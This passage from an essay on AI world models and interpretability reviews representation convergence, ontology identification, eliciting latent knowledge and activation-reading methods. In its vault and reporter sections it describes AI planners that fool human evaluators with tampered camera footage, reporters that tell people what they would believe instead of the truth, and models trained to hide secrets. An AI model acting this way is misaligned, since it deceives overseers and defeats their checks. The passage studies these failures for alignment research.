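4. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1% of the remainder.

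In one chess position, most players would keep attacking the enemy king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind these moves as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that such labels oversimplify.

They then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, four puzzles per concept. Next, the grandmasters studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, without any explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

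| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The grandmasters' scores improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but a simple calculation from their counts gives at least 0.3. The gain is probably real even with the larger error, but its cause is uncertain. The grandmasters may have learned the specific concepts, or they may just have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

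If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, people can acquire new knowledge from a machine, but this doesn't tell us how much of AlphaZero's knowledge they can learn. The researchers tested only concepts that had already passed a teachability test, and the rejected ones may have been noise, familiar ideas or things that are hard to teach. The grandmasters also learned from examples, so they might find the right move without being able to say what AlphaZero predicts will happen. Few fields have experts who can learn a new idea from four puzzles.

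### Accuracy doesn't bring legibility

Training selects codes by how good the resulting predictions are, whether or not anyone can read the codes. A more intelligent system is therefore not necessarily clearer, even though clear thinking helps people reason well. A better model of the alley has a more accurate probability for the van, but the recoding argument applies to it just as it did to the worse model.

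Designers can pursue legibility as a separate goal from accuracy. They can train a decoder along with the model, as Guei and colleagues did with MuZero, with mixed effects on playing strength. They can also restrict the network itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes designs that limit how many weights a network uses or how many units can be active at once, which leaves less room for features to overlap. On this view, ordinary designs permit this overlap, called superposition, but other designs could prevent much of it. Neither method guarantees that the legible information will include the facts a person wants to know.

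A very capable system could presumably learn to explain its predictions if training rewarded good explanations. But people would have to judge those explanations, and training the system to be honest rather than convincing is a separate problem.

### Do capable models converge on the same code?

One reason for optimism is John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that a wide range of minds will arrive at the same high-level concepts because only a small part of the detail in any one place affects things far away. For example, traffic two streets from a parked van depends on where the van is and how much of the road it blocks, but hardly at all on its upholstery. A system that predicts traffic with limited memory will therefore do better if it keeps the first two facts and drops the third. If the hypothesis is right, a capable world model should contain something close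 to the human concept of a parked van.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its main argument is that the more tasks a model must perform, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* measures how similar two models are by comparing *nearest neighbors*. For a given image, it lists the closest images in each model's latent space and counts how many appear on both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were also more similar to each other. The paper also compares language models with vision models, using captions and the matching pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors agreed with those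 of the vision models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some evidence of similarity between models was an artifact of how it was measured. Larger models have longer vectors, which can raise some similarity scores even when the vectors are unrelated. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the score for the most similar pair of layers, one from each model. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 such pairs, and two with 40 have 1,600, so the highest score will be higher by chance. To correct for both effects, they recalculated similarity many times with the captions shuffled among the pictures, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

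They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The table shows how closely the similarity score followed the language model's ability, where 1 would be a perfect correlation:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Overall geometry (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Overall geometry (Procrustes distance) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbors | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

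More capable models increasingly place the same things close together, but there is much less evidence that their latent spaces take on the same overall shape. The shared pattern of closeness is still useful to an interpreter, who can compare an unknown latent state with the known situations nearest to it.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more alike (0.864 by linear CKA) than trained ones (0.612). Some of the similarity between trained models must therefore come from their shared design rather than from anything they learned about the world.

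These studies compare how models represent images and text, not how they predict the results of actions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing such predictions in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. They trained world models on five simulated tasks, using the same type of predictor with different fixed image encoders. Over ten rounds of training, the predictors that used transformer encoders mostly came to share more neighbors, while the one that used ResNet, an older convolutional design, stayed different. Longer training didn't steadily increase the agreement.

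Li and colleagues also joined the first half of one predictor to the second half of another, with small trained networks to translate between them. These are the success rates when a planner used the combined models in two tasks, a maze and a room divided by a wall:

| First half | Second half | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
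| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

The maze results are encouraging because predictors that started from very different image features ended up similar enough for a small network to translate between them. In the wall task, two combinations failed almost completely, even though each original model solved more than half of the problems. Li and colleagues attribute this to MAE's weaker performance on that task.

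Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show what their representations are about. Suppose vans park in the alley only on market days. A feature that is active on those days might represent the van, the market or either of them. Two models could agree exactly, and a person could still give the feature the wrong name. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures like those behind the Platonic hypothesis can't solve it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is also no consensus on what the models are supposed to be converging towards.

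### What "up to recoding" leaves open

Suppose two agents bet almost perfectly on the same set of tests, such as whether a trip into the alley will meet a van, and neither agent's memory makes any distinction that is unnecessary for those bets. Nayebi proves that the two memories must then divide past experiences into the same groups, and describes them as identical "up to invertible recoding". For example, if one robot stores a 0 after meeting a van and a 1 otherwise, and the other stores 17 and 4, a two-entry dictionary translates between them.

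The theorem shows that the dictionary exists but doesn't provide it. It also doesn't cover experiences outside the tests, and large networks probably store much more than the minimum it assumes. The distinctions that the agents share can also be coarse. The simplest bets depend only on whether a result is more likely than not, so the robots could agree on every bet without either storing the probability or a picture of the van.

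How hard it is to translate a model's internal code into the situations it represents depends on the type of code. If a system gives 1,000 situations arbitrary code numbers, learning what 900 of them mean reveals nothing about the other 100 except which meanings are left. If the code is a rotated map, knowing how it represents two positions, such as one block east and one block north, is enough to translate all the others.

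Linear probes often succeed, which is encouraging because it suggests that many recodings are easy to decode. This is plausibly because each layer of a network begins by multiplying its input by a table of weights, so later layers can most easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. A network that scrambled its latent state would have to unscramble it before using it. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* also lists counterexamples, in which networks store information in curved or more complicated forms, and concludes that linearity is a useful approximation rather than a law.

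Researchers also need labeled examples to fit the dictionary. They can label the present, and a predicted future once it arrives. To label what would have followed an action the agent rejected, they need a simulator or a way to return to the same situation. They have no labels for concepts that humans haven't named. A dictionary that works for real situations may therefore fail for imagined ones, as may have happened in Vakalis's tests of LeWorldModel.

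## How could people find out what future a system expects?

People could question a system about its predictions, read the predictions out of its internal state, or build the system so that it predicts in a form they already understand. All three approaches need a link between a question in human terms, such as "Will the diamond still be there?", and whatever in the model represents the answer. Nobody has found a way to guarantee the right link. For language models, recent methods recover some information missing from the model's output, but they also produce many false claims.

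### Finding a human concept in a learned model

An agent's *ontology* is the set of things its world model contains, such as atoms, rooms or people. If a model learns its own ontology, people have to find their concepts in it, and find them again whenever it changes, which is called the *ontology identification problem*. The article *Ontology identification problem* on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, illustrates this with an imaginary agent that has unlimited computing power and should make as much diamond as possible. The goal seems easy to define, since diamond is carbon in which each atom is bonded to four other carbon atoms.

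Suppose the agent predicts its webcam images by running every possible program and trusting those that have predicted best so far. Its programmers understand the output of the best program, which is a series of images. But they don't know where in the program to look for carbon atoms, or whether it represents them at all. They could reward images of diamonds instead, but then the agent might just put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

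The programmers could also allow only programs that simulate atoms in a format they chose, and count the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbors. This works until the agent sees experiments that classical atoms can't explain. The simplest allowed program that fits what the agent sees may then describe a giant computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent would care only about diamonds in the imaginary universe around that computer, and it isn't clear what the agent would do in the real universe.

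According to the Arbital article, trouble is likely to start long before an agent discovers new physics, because any more efficient way of representing diamonds could break the programmers' definition. In a comment below the article, a reader objects that the problem comes from writing the definition by hand. The reader argues that an agent that learned the concept from experience could revise it by the same process when its model of physics changed. This is a fair point about modern systems, which learn most of their concepts, but the agent may not have learned the concept that people had in mind.

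de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tried to calculate a translation between an old model and a new one. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The method looks for two translations, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. To predict a step in the new model, for example, the agent translates its position into the old model, takes the step there and translates the result back. A search adjusts the translations until these predictions, and the expected sensor readings, are as accurate as possible. The best of ten runs gave this result:

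| Place in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |

The right-hand end of the old corridor corresponds to the right-hand end of the new one, so the goal can be translated to the new model. A question such as "Will the robot end up at the right-hand end?" could be translated in the same way. But de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. It also requires the full table of transition probabilities for both models, and nobody has such a table for people's own model of the world.

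People can't avoid the translation by asking only about what they can see. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) points out that people mostly care about things they infer, such as whether a stranger is happy, rather than what they observe, such as the stranger's smile. Suppose an AI shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give low ranks to worlds with news photographs of mass graves because they object to the massacres, but the AI concludes that they want massacres kept out of the news.

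The pointers problem is the problem of identifying what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to the things in a person's model. Some of these things have no counterpart. A person may want ghosts to be happy, but there are no ghosts whose happiness an AI could check. Trees are more likely to have a counterpart, because representing a pattern that recurs all over the Earth is useful for prediction.

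### The vault and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned this into a question about how to train a system. Their report for the Alignment Research Center describes a hypothetical building, the SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. A predictor receives the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge samples of predicted footage, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted footage they would approve of.

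Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage would show a diamond on its pedestal, so the planner would pick that plan. Earlier examples of overrated plans depended on a mistake in the model, but here the model predicts the footage correctly.

To predict the footage correctly, the model presumably has to represent the thief and the picture. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose to train a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters could result:

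- A *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and expresses it in human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robbery fails | Diamond | "Still there" | "Still there" |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | "Gone" | "Gone" |
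| A thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture | Diamond | "Gone" | "Still there" |

People can label the first two kinds of case reliably, and both reporters answer them perfectly, so training on those cases gives no reason to prefer the direct translator. But the third kind is the one that matters. Labeling errors actually favor the human simulator. If people misjudge the picture in 10 of 1,000 training cases, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990.

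Christiano and colleagues think simple training could plausibly produce the direct translator anyway. But they want a method that works however the predictor works internally, because one that succeeds on today's systems might fail without warning on more capable ones. They therefore reject any method if they can describe a possible system, even an unlikely one, on which it would fail.

Their usual test case assumes that the predictor and the people both reason with networks of variables linked by probabilities. The people's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space. Direct translation is easy to describe in this case. The reporter finds the point that contains the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault. When the variables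 are less familiar, nobody may know the right translation.

### Harder examples, or a penalty for extra work

One proposed fix is to train the reporter on harder cases, in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the case truthfully. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer's answer will be wrong, and training will correct it.

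The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all 100. It answers every training case correctly, because the operator only uses tricks that a person could understand. But if the planner later tampers with the camera by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows, this reporter will still report that the diamond is there. AI assistants could teach people more physics so that people could label a wider range of cases. Christiano and colleagues reply that the predictor may learn things more easily than any assistant could explain them, so people might never catch up.

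A second fix keeps the same examples but penalizes reporters for the computation they use. A human simulator has to reproduce a person's whole chain of reasoning, whereas a direct translator may only need to look something up. However, the computation needed for translation can grow with the size of the predictor. Suppose simulating a person always takes a billion steps, and translating takes one step for every hundred variables in the predictor. With a million variables, translation takes 10,000 steps, far fewer than simulation. With ten trillion variables, it takes 100 billion steps, and the penalty favors the human simulator.

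Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less conclusive than the others. The translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done, so a training set with difficult enough puzzles might give the translator a lasting advantage. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

### Later work on the vault problem

The Alignment Research Center then ran a contest for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of futures with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator gives the same answer for both and a direct translator doesn't, so training could reward reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that earns this reward by varying its answers at random.

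*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this difficulty. Suppose the evaluator is always right in training but wrong in some situation outside it, and the training method does not favor any particular system among those that perform perfectly in training. The method may then produce a system that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn, every system that performs well by the training measure in all situations will be dishonest in this way.

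One example is a model that learns from engineers' labels whether code is correct. It could learn to recognize correct code, or to recognize code that an engineer would call correct. These give different answers only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often training would go wrong in practice. It also assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so solving ontology identification would not remove the problem. The condition about having no preference suggests that using information about a system's internal workings, as well as its answers, might avoid the problem. Friedl and colleagues mention interpretability methods as a possible source of such information, but they don't propose a solution.

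The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* pursues that idea with a narrower aim. It aims to tell whether a model predicts footage of the diamond because the diamond will stay or because someone will tamper with the camera. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is, and in use asks it for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This depends on the model correctly extending the pattern to an evaluator better than any it has encountered, and the vault example gives reason to doubt that it will.

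### Asking another model about the activations

The closest thing to a working reporter is LatentQA, a method Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, in which a language model answers questions about another model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a typical training example. Researchers tell a model to sound triumphant in its next reply and save the activations from the end of that instruction. They then train a second model to say, from the activations alone, how the first will respond. The second model is answering a question about the future, but only about the first model's next words.

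In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples, many of which required the oracle to predict the text just before or after the activations. They then tested whether the oracles could expose secrets. In one test, 20 models had each learned to hint at a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four auditing tasks.

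The oracles can still be wrong. In another test, researchers taught models the favorite foods, sports and so on of 100 fictional people. The three openly available models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these facts when asked directly. The oracles recovered only about 14% of the facts from activations for the person's name, although those activations may represent the facts poorly. Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracles often guess wrongly and rarely express doubt.

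According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, models of this kind often reconstruct the original input text and infer the answer from that. In the vault example, a reporter that did this would be a human simulator, because reconstructing the footage and reasoning from it would reveal nothing about the thief.

Natural language autoencoders don't need labeled answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The reward increased with the accuracy of the reconstruction.

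Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, by asking it to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. So the descriptions revealed knowledge that Qwen had but couldn't state. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, which leaves less hidden knowledge to find, at least on these topics.

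An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well from a false description. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested autoencoders that began with implausible descriptions, such as calling a recipe a text about dogs. After training, one of them reconstructed activations almost as well as those that had begun with plausible descriptions, but 99.3% of the statements in its descriptions were still implausible. The recoding argument applies to English sentences too, since the two models only have to use the same code, whatever the sentences mean in English.

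Bazzani and Mossing improved accuracy by adding a judge that rewards true claims and penalizes false ones. But the judge can only score claims it can check, and the same limit applies to the people who label cases in the vault. When Bazzani and Mossing used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague, so they now use it only briefly at the end.

The weakness most relevant to planning concerns what would have happened under different conditions. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right answer 30 times and then a wrong one. When Qwen chose a wrong answer, they checked whether the descriptions showed that the square had caused the mistake. Neither longer training nor a better design improved performance on this test. They also cite a later study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several methods that use activations were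 no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change a model's behavior. They suggest that activations may contain little information of this kind.

Comparing a planner's activations for two proposed actions might help show how the futures it expects differ. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts an original model's activations from those of a retrained copy and describes the difference, which revealed the secret word for most of the retrained models. The experiments compared only models and did not test comparisons between expected futures.

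### Other routes to a readable prediction

Three other approaches don't depend on a language model's account of activations:

| Approach | A recent result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Train a decoder with the world model | People could complete 14 of 16 Minecraft tasks inside Dreamer 4 | Shows what a camera would see |
| Write the world model as code or causal structure | Programs written by a language model supported strong play in most of ten games | Hard to write for streets and people |
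| Recover the model from the agent's choices | Accurate transition probabilities in an environment with 20 states | Needs a complete list of states and many questions |

Decoders, such as those for MuZero and Dreamer 4, are the most developed method. But the SmartVault's predictor also produces clear images, which mislead the people who watch them. A decoder helps only if it shows facts that the camera doesn't, such as the diamond's true position, and training it to show them requires labels for those facts.

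People can read such facts directly in a world model written as a program. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model turn the rules of ten games into programs, which a search algorithm then used to plan. In nine of the games, the resulting player matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing without such a program. However, the method relied on written rules, which most situations outside games lack.

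Code or a causal diagram can also be formally explicit and still hard to understand. Arbital suggests limiting an agent to models written in a causal language, so that people could look for "the cause of pictures of diamonds". But it points out that the best model in that language might be a network that simulates another program, with the diamonds hidden inside that program.

Richens and colleagues query an agent's policy and infer its world model from its choices and its goal. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses the choices and a world model to infer the goal. People have to supply the list of states for the queries, so the method can't reveal a kind of event they haven't thought of.

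### Proposals that depend on a legible world model

Some researchers want to base safety on world models that people can inspect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) combines three parts: a world model that describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI will meet the specification under that model. The framework allows world models ranging from trained simulators that nobody can read to causal models that experts have fully checked.

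The proof is only as reliable as the model it uses. Suppose a verifier proves that a delivery robot will injure someone on at most one trip in a million. If the model assigns 0.1% of the probability for each trip to the wrong outcomes, the true rate could be about one in a thousand. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues more broadly that proofs about the physical world will hold at best for rough approximations of it.

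Supporters can reply that a model can give cautious ranges instead of exact probabilities. If it puts the chance of a van in the alley between 0.2 and 0.4, the verifier could guarantee that the alley is worth at least 11.2 points, its value at 0.4. The system could also switch to a safe fallback when observations contradict the model. This seems workable for a machine with a narrow task. For an AI that acts freely in a city, the ranges might have to be so wide that no useful plan passes verification. The specification also has to use concepts, such as "injured person", that the model represents correctly, which raises the problem of ontology identification again.

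*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a different use of an explicit model, in a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. People could use the system as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another agent's plan will cause harm and blocks the plan if that chance is too high. The Scientist AI would treat "the guard said that the diamond is safe" as an observation to explain, which may have causes other than a safe diamond.

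Friedl and colleagues state that their results apply to Scientist AI even though it isn't an agent. A defender could answer that the theorem covers only training methods with no preference among systems that perform equally well, and that Scientist AI is supposed to prefer theories that explain the data simply. If a thief is the simplest explanation for everything in the data, including what the guard said, the system should report the thief. But Christiano and colleagues found that a penalty for complexity could also favor the wrong reporter. When the world model is large and unfamiliar, describing what people would believe may be simpler than translating what the model represents.
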